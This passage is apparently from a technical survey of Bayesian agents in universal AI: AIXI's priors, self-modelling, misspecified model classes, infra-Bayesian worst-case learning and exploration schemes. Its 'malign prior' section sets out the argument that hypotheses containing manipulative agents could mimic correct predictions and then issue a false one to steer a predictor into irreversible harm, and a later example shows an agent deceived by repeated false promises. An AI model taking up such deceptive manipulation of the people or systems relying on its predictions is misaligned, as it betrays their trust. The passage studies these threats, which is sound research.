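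Earlier results had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, a class of strategies can't have four attractive properties at once. One of them, purity, requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that picks only actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle class lacks purity. It contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs and does the opposite of what the $t$-th program would do at step $t$. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one conflicts with this strategy at some step.

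Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. A rational player randomises only when both sides have exactly the same expected payoff, and adding a tiny random amount to the payoffs destroys such ties. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real-valued changes would take the game out of their countable class, and that the oracle has enough influence on the mixture to make the values exactly equal. This is correct, but it makes the result depend on ties that real payoffs would rarely produce.

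Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the right ones, though nobody can tell when they are close. At stage $k$, the program holds provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks them by running the programs in those questions for $k$ steps. If it finds an inconsistency, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle.

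The 2016 paper did not fully prove that its class meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing construction, and showed that Bayesian players who know they are in a repeated game come close to an equilibrium. When the players don't know the game, a prior that contains the true environment is not enough to ensure this. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. One wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third, though each could do better by changing its play. Each has a grain of truth, but keeps repeating its sequence because its prior gives great weight to disaster if it deviates. Agents that explore more, using Thompson sampling, do approach equilibrium in any unknown computable game, and Wyeth and colleagues confirm that limit-computable strategies are enough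 for this.

All the agents must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues describe the shared oracle as consistency computed in advance. Trading programs from rival firms would have no such shared oracle, so the theorem shows that mutual prediction is coherent in principle, but not how separately built agents could achieve it.

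### Agents that model themselves

An agent is part of its own world, even when there are no other learners in it. AIXI predicts its observations but treats its actions as coming from outside that world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct fix, called joint AIXI, which predicts actions and observations together as a single sequence that one program might have produced.

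They tested the idea on about the simplest possible environment, which returns the agent's last action as its reward, 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct record of rewards shrinks to zero, so its total error is unbounded, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays below $\ln(1/w)$. The cause is a loss of support, because these action sequences are uncomputable and so no program in the class produces the whole record of actions and rewards, even though the rule linking them is trivial.

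Normalizing the mixture removes this failure. Some programs in the class stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them at every step to add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for stochastic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

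The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. A deployed agent picks its own, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a sequence that defeats it. They observe that people have usually assumed, without proof, that this design fails. Wyeth thinks critics have seriously exaggerated AIXI's flaws in general. Critics often suggest that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware because it lacks a self-model, but Wyeth holds that nobody has made a convincing case that an approximation of AIXI would do so. The theorems are consistent with his view but don't establish it, since nobody has proved that joint AIXI learns well from its own actions.

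Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict itself, but they use a hypothesis class large enough to contain the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent's actions become evidence about the world it is in. If the true universe has positive prior weight, the agent's predictions about itself and other agents converge to the truth.

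Predicting an agent and its surroundings together can lower the error bound when the surroundings contain similar agents. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits, and its surroundings consist of a copy of it plus 200 bits of other rules. Separate models of the agent and surroundings take 1,000 and 1,200 bits, which gives a bound of about 1,525 nats. A single program that uses the agent's code twice takes only about 1,200 bits, which gives a bound of about 832 nats. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ less or not at all. But Meulemans and colleagues proved that, averaged over the prior, the joint predictor's total error is never larger than that of the separate models.

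Self-prediction also changes what the agent does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose the agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice as itself with probability $s$, whatever that choice is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $2s$ and defecting has $3 - 2s$, so the agent cooperates if $s$ is above 75%, as it will be against an exact copy. Critics object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this objection wrongly treats the choice as an intervention from outside the world.

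To ensure that the prior contains the true environment, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes and propose a new oracle that answers questions about the mixture's predictions. The new oracle doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, but it requires all agents to have the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both approaches are uncomputable and require agents to share an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect the prior of any practical approximation, including one built on neural networks, to exclude the true environment, and they leave open how much this would worsen its predictions.

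### Signs that support is missing

The obvious symptom of a prior that omits the true environment is error that more data does not reduce, but noise has the same effect. If Right really gives a reward half the time, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.693 nats per press, using the usual measure, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result. The mixture of A and B has a loss of about 0.916 per press in the long run. An engineer who sees only the 0.916 can't tell how much of it comes from noise.

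Comparing the mixture with a rival predictor distinguishes the two. If the true environment has weight $w$, it outscores the mixture by at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats. A rival chosen in advance has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever outscoring the true environment by $\ln 1000$ nats. A rival's lead of more than $\ln(1000/w)$ nats over the mixture is therefore strong evidence that no candidate of weight $w$ or more is true. For A and B, whose smaller weight is 0.4, the threshold is 7.8 nats. A rival that always predicts 50% would typically pass it after about fifty presses of Right.

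The test is never conclusive for the class of all computable environments, because that class has no smallest prior weight. A lead of 500 nats implies only that the true program, if there is one, is probably longer than about 700 bits.

Large swings in the posterior are another sign that the prior may not contain the true environment. The true environment's weight has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever falling to a thousandth of its prior value. If the weights of A and B have each fallen that far at some point, probably neither is true. When Right gives a reward half the time, both weights fall that far within 500 presses more often than not. Both this test and the comparison with a rival need somebody to keep pressing Right, because an agent that has settled on Left gathers no evidence about Right.

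When other learners are present, an agent can find evidence that its prior lacks support by comparing the reward it expects with the reward it gets. Under prior support, its forecast of its own future reward becomes accurate, so if it keeps expecting more than it gets, the prior doesn't support the true environment. In matching pennies, a player can win half the rounds on average against any opponent by tossing a coin. A Bayes-optimal player that knows the game and has prior support will therefore eventually win at least about half the rounds. If it keeps winning only 45% of them, its opponent is probably following a strategy that its model class doesn't contain.

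## When the prior is badly weighted or leaves the truth out

Prior support is a weak condition. An agent can meet it and still never try its best action if its prior puts most of the weight on candidate environments in which that action would be disastrous. Practical agents will often fail to meet even this condition.

### Dogmatic priors

Suppose an agent has two levers. The one it knows gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull, and it has never tried the other. Its prior gives probability 0.9 to a candidate in which pulling the new lever ends all reward from then on, and 0.1 to a candidate in which the new lever always gives 1. The new lever has a value of $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, against 0.5 for the known one, so the agent never pulls it. Since the two candidates agree about the known lever, pulling that lever never changes their probabilities. If the new lever really gives 1, the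 agent misses out on 0.5 per step forever, even though it predicts its own rewards perfectly.

A more patient agent explored more on the two-button machine, but patience doesn't help here, because ruin is permanent and the value of trying the new lever is 0.1 for every discount factor. If the agent's prior gave ruin a probability below one half, it would pull the new lever at once and learn the truth after one pull.

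Leike and Hutter proved that the same thing can happen to AIXI, with almost any behavior in place of the known lever. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever from the agent's first departure. Then form a new mixture,

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

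Only the ratio of the two weights in $\xi'$, $1:\varepsilon$, matters. Every computable environment still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so prior support holds. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Departing from $\pi$ brings reward only under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it will keep following a policy that it expects to earn 2% of the maximum reward.

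Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also gets a third of the bits right, while a coin toss would get half. They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Each program in this prior begins with an $m$-bit key that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All keys are equally likely, so no action seems to make any difference and every policy is optimal.

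The result applies to Bayesian agents in general if the designer may reweight the prior freely, with some exceptions. Later punishment will not deter an agent that predicts sequences and cares only about its next reward. Ergodic Markov processes are also an exception if the agent's horizon grows without limit, because every candidate environment allows recovery. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this case.

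### Why the universal machine matters more for action than for prediction

AIXI's weights depend on the lengths of programs on a universal machine, a general-purpose computer chosen by the designer. The choice has little effect on prediction, because one universal machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length $c$ bits. Changing machines therefore divides a candidate's weight by at most $2^c$ and adds at most $c \ln 2$ nats to the bound on total error. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs a translator of only 7 bits to run ordinary programs, which adds about 5 nats to the bound over the agent's whole life.

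The same 7 bits can determine everything the agent does. A passive predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, so the data gradually correct a bad prior, but an agent's data depend on the actions it chooses based on its beliefs. The dogmatic agent never departs from $\pi$, so it never makes the prediction error that would correct its beliefs, and the error bound holds trivially.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. Requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine does not solve the problem. A dogmatic machine still has a short description if $\pi$ is as simple as "always press Left", and we would still have to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a preferred weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists.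 A claim that AIXI acts well is therefore incomplete without a specified prior, unless the designer adds enough exploration to overcome the prior's bias.

This failure won't show up in the agent's prediction record, but an engineer can look for actions whose estimated value comes entirely from the prior, then shift the prior by a few bits and rerun the planner to see whether the decision changes. In the lever example, moving the odds of ruin from 9:1 to just below even, a shift of little more than 3 bits, reverses the decision.

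### The malign prior argument

Dogmatic priors need a perverse choice of machine, but Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that an ordinary simplicity prior might also mislead, because some of its short programs could contain agents that predict our observations in order to influence us. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a short version of the argument. Very simple rules can generate complex worlds, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbors. A short program can therefore specify a universe in which intelligent beings with preferences evolve. They might work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with a simplicity prior, and that their own universe is one of the hypotheses in that prior. They would then have a reason to make their universe's output match that predictor's data until a false prediction could serve their purposes.

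The beings' program might be shorter than the true model of the robot's world. To predict what a robot's camera records, the true model has to specify physics and then pick out one camera at one place and time, which takes many bits. The beings could work out for themselves which data streams matter, so their program need not contain that information.

Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 bits and the manipulators' program 980. The manipulators' program starts with about a million times the weight, and keeps that advantage for as long as both programs predict correctly. When it finally makes a false prediction, the mixture assigns the truth a probability of about one in a million. The resulting loss is 14 nats, well within the bound of about 693, and the manipulators' program then loses its weight. The convergence theorems still hold, but they offer little protection if that one error leads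 the agent to do something irreversible.

One objection, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't literally use it or simulate anyone who does. A real predictor would use a computable approximation, which those beings might be able to simulate. But an approximation with little computing power couldn't run whole universes, so it might also exclude the beings who would manipulate it.

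The beings would also have trouble controlling their program's output, because they can't observe it and can't tell from anything in their world which events it records. Christiano replies that they don't need to know, since they could easily influence many of the places a simple rule might read from. He thinks such rules have more weight in the prior than rules that happen to record one particular camera.

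Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) proposes an agent whose prior penalises slow programs. Wei Dai suggested that the agent's most probable world-model might be an alien superintelligence that predicts the human operator efficiently, then manipulates them. Cohen replied that the aliens' prediction method would run faster without the aliens, so the penalty should favour the method alone. Wei Dai countered that the method alone might take more bits to specify than a mind with a reason to invent it. He gave the example of a robot stranded on an empty planet. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with that goal, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be longer. If the speed penalty is mild enough for a slow but accurate model of physics to win, program length will also decide between the other candidates.

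Cohen thought that general-purpose minds would be much slower because of their generality. Christiano answered that a program could avoid most of that slowdown by having the innermost part of one loop built in. Cohen eventually estimated about a one-in-five chance that manipulators would dominate his original prior at some stage, which he conceded was very high. He considered a full mixture more vulnerable to manipulators than his own agent, which acts on its single most probable model. In a mixture, manipulators could combine their weight, and a fiftieth of the total might be enough.

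The disagreement is about program lengths, which nobody knows how to calculate and which depend on the choice of universal machine. A difference of twenty bits would settle it, and switching machines can easily change the difference by that much. The argument therefore establishes a possibility that the error bounds don't rule out, but gives no good estimate of its probability.

### When no candidate is true

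A model class is misspecified when none of its candidates is the true environment. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent's only two candidates put the probability of heads at 20% and 90%. At each step the agent can either bet on heads, for a reward of 1 if it is right, or take a safe reward of 0.7. It sees every toss, whether or not it bets.

Each head multiplies the odds of the 90% candidate against the 20% candidate by 4.5, and each tail divides them by 8. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by

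$$0.6 \ln 4.5 - 0.4 \ln 8 \approx 0.07$$

nats per toss. Chance dominates for the first several hundred tosses, but after 10,000 the agent is almost certainly convinced of 90%. It then bets every time, expecting 0.9 and getting 0.6, and loses 0.1 a step forever compared with the safe reward. The disappointing results don't change its mind because the only alternative explains them even worse. More exploration wouldn't help, as the agent already sees everything.

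Robert Berk proved a general version of this in 1966. For independent observations from a fixed source, and under certain technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence (also called relative entropy), the measure of error used in the bounds above. Closeness in this sense need not lead to good decisions:

| Candidates for the chance of heads | Closest candidate | Its divergence from the truth, in nats | Agent's eventual choice | Loss per step |
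|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.311 | Bet | 0.1 |
| 0.35, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.129 | Safe reward | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.054 | Bet | 0.1 |

If 0.35 replaces 0.2, the agent chooses correctly, but for the wrong reason. Adding 0.75 then improves its predictions but makes its behavior worse, because 0.75 and the true value are on opposite sides of the safe reward. So when the model class is misspecified, a better prediction score is poor evidence of better decisions.

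Bayesian learning can also fail to find the best candidate available. In 2017 Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen fitted curves to data in which some points were exact and others noisy, using models that assumed equal noise everywhere. The candidates included the true curve, a flat line, but the posterior favored complicated curves that predicted worse, because an average of several bad candidates can fit such data better than any single one. Their remedy is to give each observation less than its full weight in Bayes' rule, which slows learning.

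David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that an agent's good performance within its model class implies little about its behavior outside it. Suppose every model in the class treats observations as independent tosses of a possibly biased coin. A policy could choose well except while heads and tails strictly alternate, when it chooses badly. Every model gives 40 steps of alternation a probability of less than one in a trillion, so this flaw barely lowers the policy's expected reward. In a world that always alternates, the agent chooses badly forever. Adding that world to the class doesn't solve the problem, because a policy could have the same flaw for some other regular sequence that no model in the class predicts.

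Bayes-optimal agents are less prone to such arbitrary faults, but Matolcsi constructs a case in which one is deceived by a series of false promises. The agent's actions have no effect on its observations, which spell out in Morse code that it will get a large reward if it keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain step. The agent complies if the only candidates that predicted such a message are those in which the promise is true. The large reward doesn't come, and the agent receives a new message with an apology and another promise. With a suitable prior, the agent keeps taking the action for a substantial part of its effective lifetime, although no candidate contains a trap.

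That prior is contrived, and there is some evidence that simplicity priors do better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor, which AIXI uses, learns that every second bit of a sequence is the same even if the bits in between follow no computable pattern, in which case its model class doesn't contain the true source. When Matolcsi wrote, it was still an open question whether this extends to regularities that hold only with some fixed probability. He also did not know whether a planner using this prior would resist the false promises.

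### Planning for the worst case

Since no prior can cover every environment, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) proposes a theory of learning that doesn't require the true environment to be among the candidates. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy traces the theory's main idea to imprecise probability, which had been used mostly by economists and decision theorists.

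An infra-Bayesian candidate, or law, describes the environment only in part. For each situation and action, it gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. "The chance of heads is between 0.5 and 0.7" is a law, and the chance may vary within those limits from toss to toss. The agent rates a policy by its worst case, as if an adversary, whom theorists call Murphy, knew the policy and chose the most harmful distribution that the law allows at each step:

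$$V^{\pi}_{\text{law}} = \min_{\mu\ \text{allowed by the law}} V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Regret under a law is the highest worst-case value any policy could have minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. A class of laws is learnable if some learning rule makes this regret go to zero under every law in the class as the discount factor approaches 1. Matolcsi reports Kosoy's proof that laws with finitely many states are learnable as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

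If the true environment obeys a learnable law, the agent therefore does at least about as well in the long run as any policy could guarantee knowing only that the law holds. Suppose the agent with the coin has three laws, which put the chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.3, between 0.5 and 0.7, and between 0.8 and 1. The true chance, 0.6, obeys the middle law. Under that law, betting might be worth only 0.5 a step, so the safe reward of 0.7 is the most the agent could guarantee, and its long-run reward will be at least close to that. If the safe reward were 0.55, the guarantee would fall to 0.55, and the agent could miss out on 0.05 a step forever, since betting is really worth 0.6. Some safety proposals apply a similar pessimism to unfamiliar events.

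A law that describes the world only roughly can be enough to rule out a fault. In an example adapted from Matolcsi, observations are bad at exactly those steps whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), and a faulty policy errs at every step while it sees this pattern. Each bad observation adds 10 to the agent's loss and each error adds 1. The class contains a law under which observations at steps divisible by 4 or 9 are good and Murphy controls the rest. If Murphy made all the rest bad, two thirds of observations would be bad and the agent's average loss would be 6.67 a step. The square-free pattern makes only 60.8% of observations bad, but it also triggers the errors, which brings the average loss to 7.08. Murphy would therefore choose the pattern, so a policy with this fault has high regret under the law, and an agent that has learned the class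 can't have the fault.

The protection disappears if events go better for the agent than any law in the class can explain. Under laws about independent tosses, the agent can still have the fault that strict alternation triggers. Murphy would need enough control over each toss to do something worse in order to keep up the alternation, so low regret doesn't require the agent to prepare for it. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. The rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which no malevolent power would have allowed. None of its laws covers this situation, so nothing in the theory prevents it from touching the stove.

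An obvious fix is to add laws that limit the average harm from everything the agent doesn't model. But the average has to be taken over some time period, and an environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate any law with a fixed period. A law averaged over the agent's whole lifetime would depend on the discount factor, which the definition of learnability doesn't permit. Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", though he thinks the theory may be a step towards better ones. He also notes that finding the optimal infra-Bayesian policy is usually intractable.

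Later papers give more quantitative results. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on regret in the simplest setting, where only the current action matters. The upper bounds are for a learning algorithm called IUCB. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the analysis to problems with changing states. Its laws can leave much of the environment unspecified. One kind assigns a recommended action to each state and specifies only a minimum for the average of the reward plus a score for the next state when the agent takes that action. It makes no prediction about other actions. These bounds can help address how much experience an agent needs, but they still compare the agent with the worst case its laws allow. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) likewise evaluates its agents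 on worst-case performance, which is the quantity they plan to maximise.

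## Choosing how the agent explores

An agent explores when it takes an action that looks worse than another in order to learn what the action does. A Bayes-optimal agent does this if it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up now, as it did at first on the two-button machine. It stops once it no longer expects such a gain, and in a large model class that can be too soon, whatever the prior. Theorists have therefore designed agents that explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. The designs differ in what triggers exploration, how long each bout lasts, and whether the agent commits to finishing a bout.

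### AIXI stops too soon

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Leike's version of Orseau's theorem covers every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments. For each such prior, there is a computable environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent's gap is exactly one half from some step onwards. Dogmatic priors have to be constructed deliberately, whereas this failure can occur with any of these priors.

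The proof starts from an environment with a home state, where the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for every step it stays. If it leaves, it goes on a trip with no reward. A trip that begins at step $t$ lasts until only $1/t$ of the discount weight remains, so later trips are longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a trip takes 66 steps if it begins at step 1,000 and 132 if it begins at step 1,000,000.

Suppose the agent kept making trips forever. Its value at the start of a trip is at most $1/t$, and because predictions merge on-policy, its forecast of that value must also shrink to zero. But the environment is deterministic, so the environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$, and staying at home is always worth at least $w/2$ in the mixture. A Bayes-optimal agent would stay at home once its forecast for a trip fell below $w/2$, so it must eventually stop making trips.

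A second environment is identical until some step after the agent's last trip, when leaving starts to give a reward of 1 at every step. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it stays at home and receives 0.5 at every step forever. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent predicts its own rewards perfectly throughout.

### Why strong optimality requires chance

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Adding exploration to an agent therefore can't make it strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these environments if its policy remains deterministic.

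Suppose an agent has two buttons, Up with reward 0.5 and Down with reward 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Pressing Down three times in a row lowers the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to about 0.36. A strongly optimal policy can lose this much only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never again presses Down three times in a row. In a second environment, which differs only after step $T$, the third consecutive Down and every Down that follows it give a reward of 1. Pressing Down forever is then worth 0.81, but the policy never reaches these rewards and gets at most 0.5. The required run length depends on $\gamma$ (29 presses for $\gamma = 0.99$), but the gap between the value of pressing Down forever and the policy's value is always at least 0.25. Kim and Lee note that the theorem therefore also rules out strong $\varepsilon$-optimality for deterministic policies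 whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25.

The argument depends on knowing $T$ in advance, which is possible only if the policy is deterministic. Suppose the agent presses Down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time. At step 1,000,000 this probability is 1%, and the expected loss of value is about 0.005. Yet the chance that a run of three Downs begins at step $t$ is about $1/t$, and these chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many such runs. Its value never drops much during a run, because value depends only on what happens from the present onward, and even after two Downs the agent will almost certainly press Up next.

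Older papers can mislead readers about whether strong asymptotic optimality is possible. In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed it as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem, and a year later Leike and colleagues described the question as open for randomized policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) settled the question in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* by constructing a policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal.

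### How far ahead the agent looks

An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, infinitely often. If it stops earlier, it can miss a reward at the end of a long path that is still near enough to matter. The discount function sets the effective horizon, so it determines how much time exploration takes.

Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal when the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, which makes the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Suppose Up gives a reward of 0.5 and Down gives 0.25. An exploratory run has to last from some step $t$ to step $2t$, and each one lowers the average of the agent's values so far by at least 1/64. If the agent makes infinitely many runs, this average never converges to the optimum. If it makes finitely many, a second environment can place a high reward at the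 end of a later run that the agent never makes, and the agent's value there is at least 1/8 below the optimum.

Under geometric discounting, where the horizon is fixed, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. The agent is not computable, and they prove that no deterministic computable policy can be weakly optimal, because anyone who has the policy's program can write an environment that runs it and rewards only the action the policy does not choose.

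### Exploring at random

The simplest remedy is to take a random action now and then, with a probability that falls as the agent learns. This works in ordinary Markov problems, but in general environments it can fail even if the agent explores infinitely often.

One difficulty is making exploration last long enough. If the agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, the chance of exploring at three consecutive steps is about $1/t^3$. The sum of these chances over all steps is finite, so the agent explores three times in a row only finitely often and may never find the reward for pressing Down.

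An agent that explores at rate $1/t$ can also miss opportunities that appear at ever longer intervals, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. For example, a door might be open only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over the agent's infinite life, the expected number of times it explores while the door is open is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1$. After the first 1,000 steps, the chance that it ever does so again is below 0.2%. The same problem arises with rarer opportunities if the exploration rate declines more slowly. An agent that explores with probability $1/\ln t$ will try this door infinitely often, but it will try only finitely many times a door that opens at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before.

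Lattimore and Hutter's agent overcomes the first difficulty by exploring in bursts. It works in deterministic environments as follows:

1. Go through a fixed list of all candidates and adopt the first that is consistent with the history.
2. Usually, take the best action according to that candidate.
3. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, begin a burst of random actions lasting about $\ln t$ steps.

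The true environment has a finite position on the list, so the agent changes its adopted candidate only finitely many times. If the final candidate led to bad actions for a lasting fraction of the time, infinitely many exploration bursts would begin at bad moments, and in one of them the random actions would happen to match the optimal policy for long enough to refute the candidate. The fraction of steps used for exploring also goes to zero (only about 95 of the first million steps are exploratory), so the agent is weakly optimal. It can still miss the door forever, because the gap is large only near the steps when the door opens, and weak optimality allows that.

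With two buttons, about one burst in a billion matches a particular sequence of 30 presses. The expected number of bursts by step $n$ is only about $\ln n$, so the agent would typically need something like $e^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ steps to produce that sequence.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling directs exploration towards policies that might be good. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for bandits. Leike and colleagues analyse a version for general environments:

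1. Draw one candidate at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight.
2. Follow the policy that is optimal for that candidate for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior and draw again, reducing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ that defines the horizon towards zero over time.

On the two-button machine, a Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ stops pressing Right once the probability of candidate A has fallen to 1/7. A Thompson sampler at that point still draws A one time in seven on average. Suppose it draws A and presses Right for 29 steps. If A is true, the odds of A typically rise from 1:6 to billions to one, and the agent usually presses Right from then on. If B is true, the agent gets about 8.7 fewer rewards on average, and the odds of A fall so low that it will hardly ever draw A again.

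Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, whatever the discount function. The intuition sorts the candidates by how much reward they promise:

- A candidate that promises too much loses weight when the agent draws it, because the rewards are disappointing.
- A candidate that promises too little may predict correctly while the agent follows it, but it loses weight when the agent draws a better candidate and earns more than the pessimistic one allows.
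- The true environment keeps some weight, so the agent never stops drawing candidates whose policies are good.

In noisy environments, bad luck can look like evidence against a candidate, so the full proof uses a different argument. If a candidate's posterior weight never falls below 1%, the agent draws it twice in succession with probability at least 1 in 10,000. The candidate's optimal policy is therefore a small but fixed part of the agent's own behaviour, and merging applies to that behaviour. Once predictions for the agent's behaviour as a whole are accurate enough, they must also be accurate for that candidate's policy, and the agent can then compare policies correctly.

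Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to a plan based on one sampled candidate environment. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and in candidate $\nu_k$, pressing the other button twice after step $k$ leads to a reward of 1. There are infinitely many such candidates, and at any step the agent has not yet ruled out those with larger $k$, so it will eventually sample another one. If none is true, the best move after one wasted press is to return to the first button. The agent presses the second button again anyway, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its value falls at least 0.045 below the optimum infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues later cited their paper when describing it as weakly optimal.

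Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a bandit always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99. One of 1,000 other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and loses 10 units of reward in 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 of the zero-reward arms on average, losing at least one unit on each. It needs roughly 50,000 steps to catch up, even if it abandons each bad arm after a single pull. Whether the exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will run, which is not a factor in an asymptotic theorem.

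### Exploring for information

Two other agents explore when they expect to learn something. They measure this by the expected information gain over the next $m$ steps,

$$G_m(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}_m\big(\nu^{\pi}\,\big\|\,\xi^{\pi}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_m$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of candidate $\nu$ and of the mixture if the agent follows $\pi$. The gain is also the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain the agent is about its environment. It is zero when all the remaining candidates agree about what $\pi$ would lead to.

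When the probability of A is 1/7, one press of Right has an expected information gain of 0.098 nats, and one press of Left has none. An agent that sought only unpredictable results would press Left forever and learn nothing, because Left is a fair coin with 0.693 nats of entropy, compared with 0.598 for Right.

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, combines AIXI with an information seeker:

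1. Set a threshold that shrinks towards zero over time, and compute the largest information gain available within the effective horizon.
2. If the gain exceeds the threshold, follow the most informative policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal action and check again.

The agent can't explore too often, because the amount it can learn is limited. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the initial entropy is 6.9 nats. If the threshold stayed at 0.01 nats, an agent whose environment was drawn from the prior would explore at most 691 times on average. When the agent isn't exploring, it expects to learn little from any course of action, so its predictions are nearly correct even for actions it avoids. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Like Thompson sampling,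 though, BayesExp commits to a full horizon of possibly worthless actions, and its value drops each time it explores.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, called Inq for "inquisitive", drops this commitment. An *expedition* of length $m$ is the $m$-step plan with the largest expected information gain. At each step, Inq does the following:

1. For every length $m$, consider the expedition that would begin now and those that would have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago.
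2. Take the next action of each such expedition with probability $\min\{1/(m^2(m+1)),\ \eta\,G\}$, where $G$ is the expedition's expected gain when it began and $\eta$ is a constant.
3. With the remaining probability, take the Bayes-optimal action.

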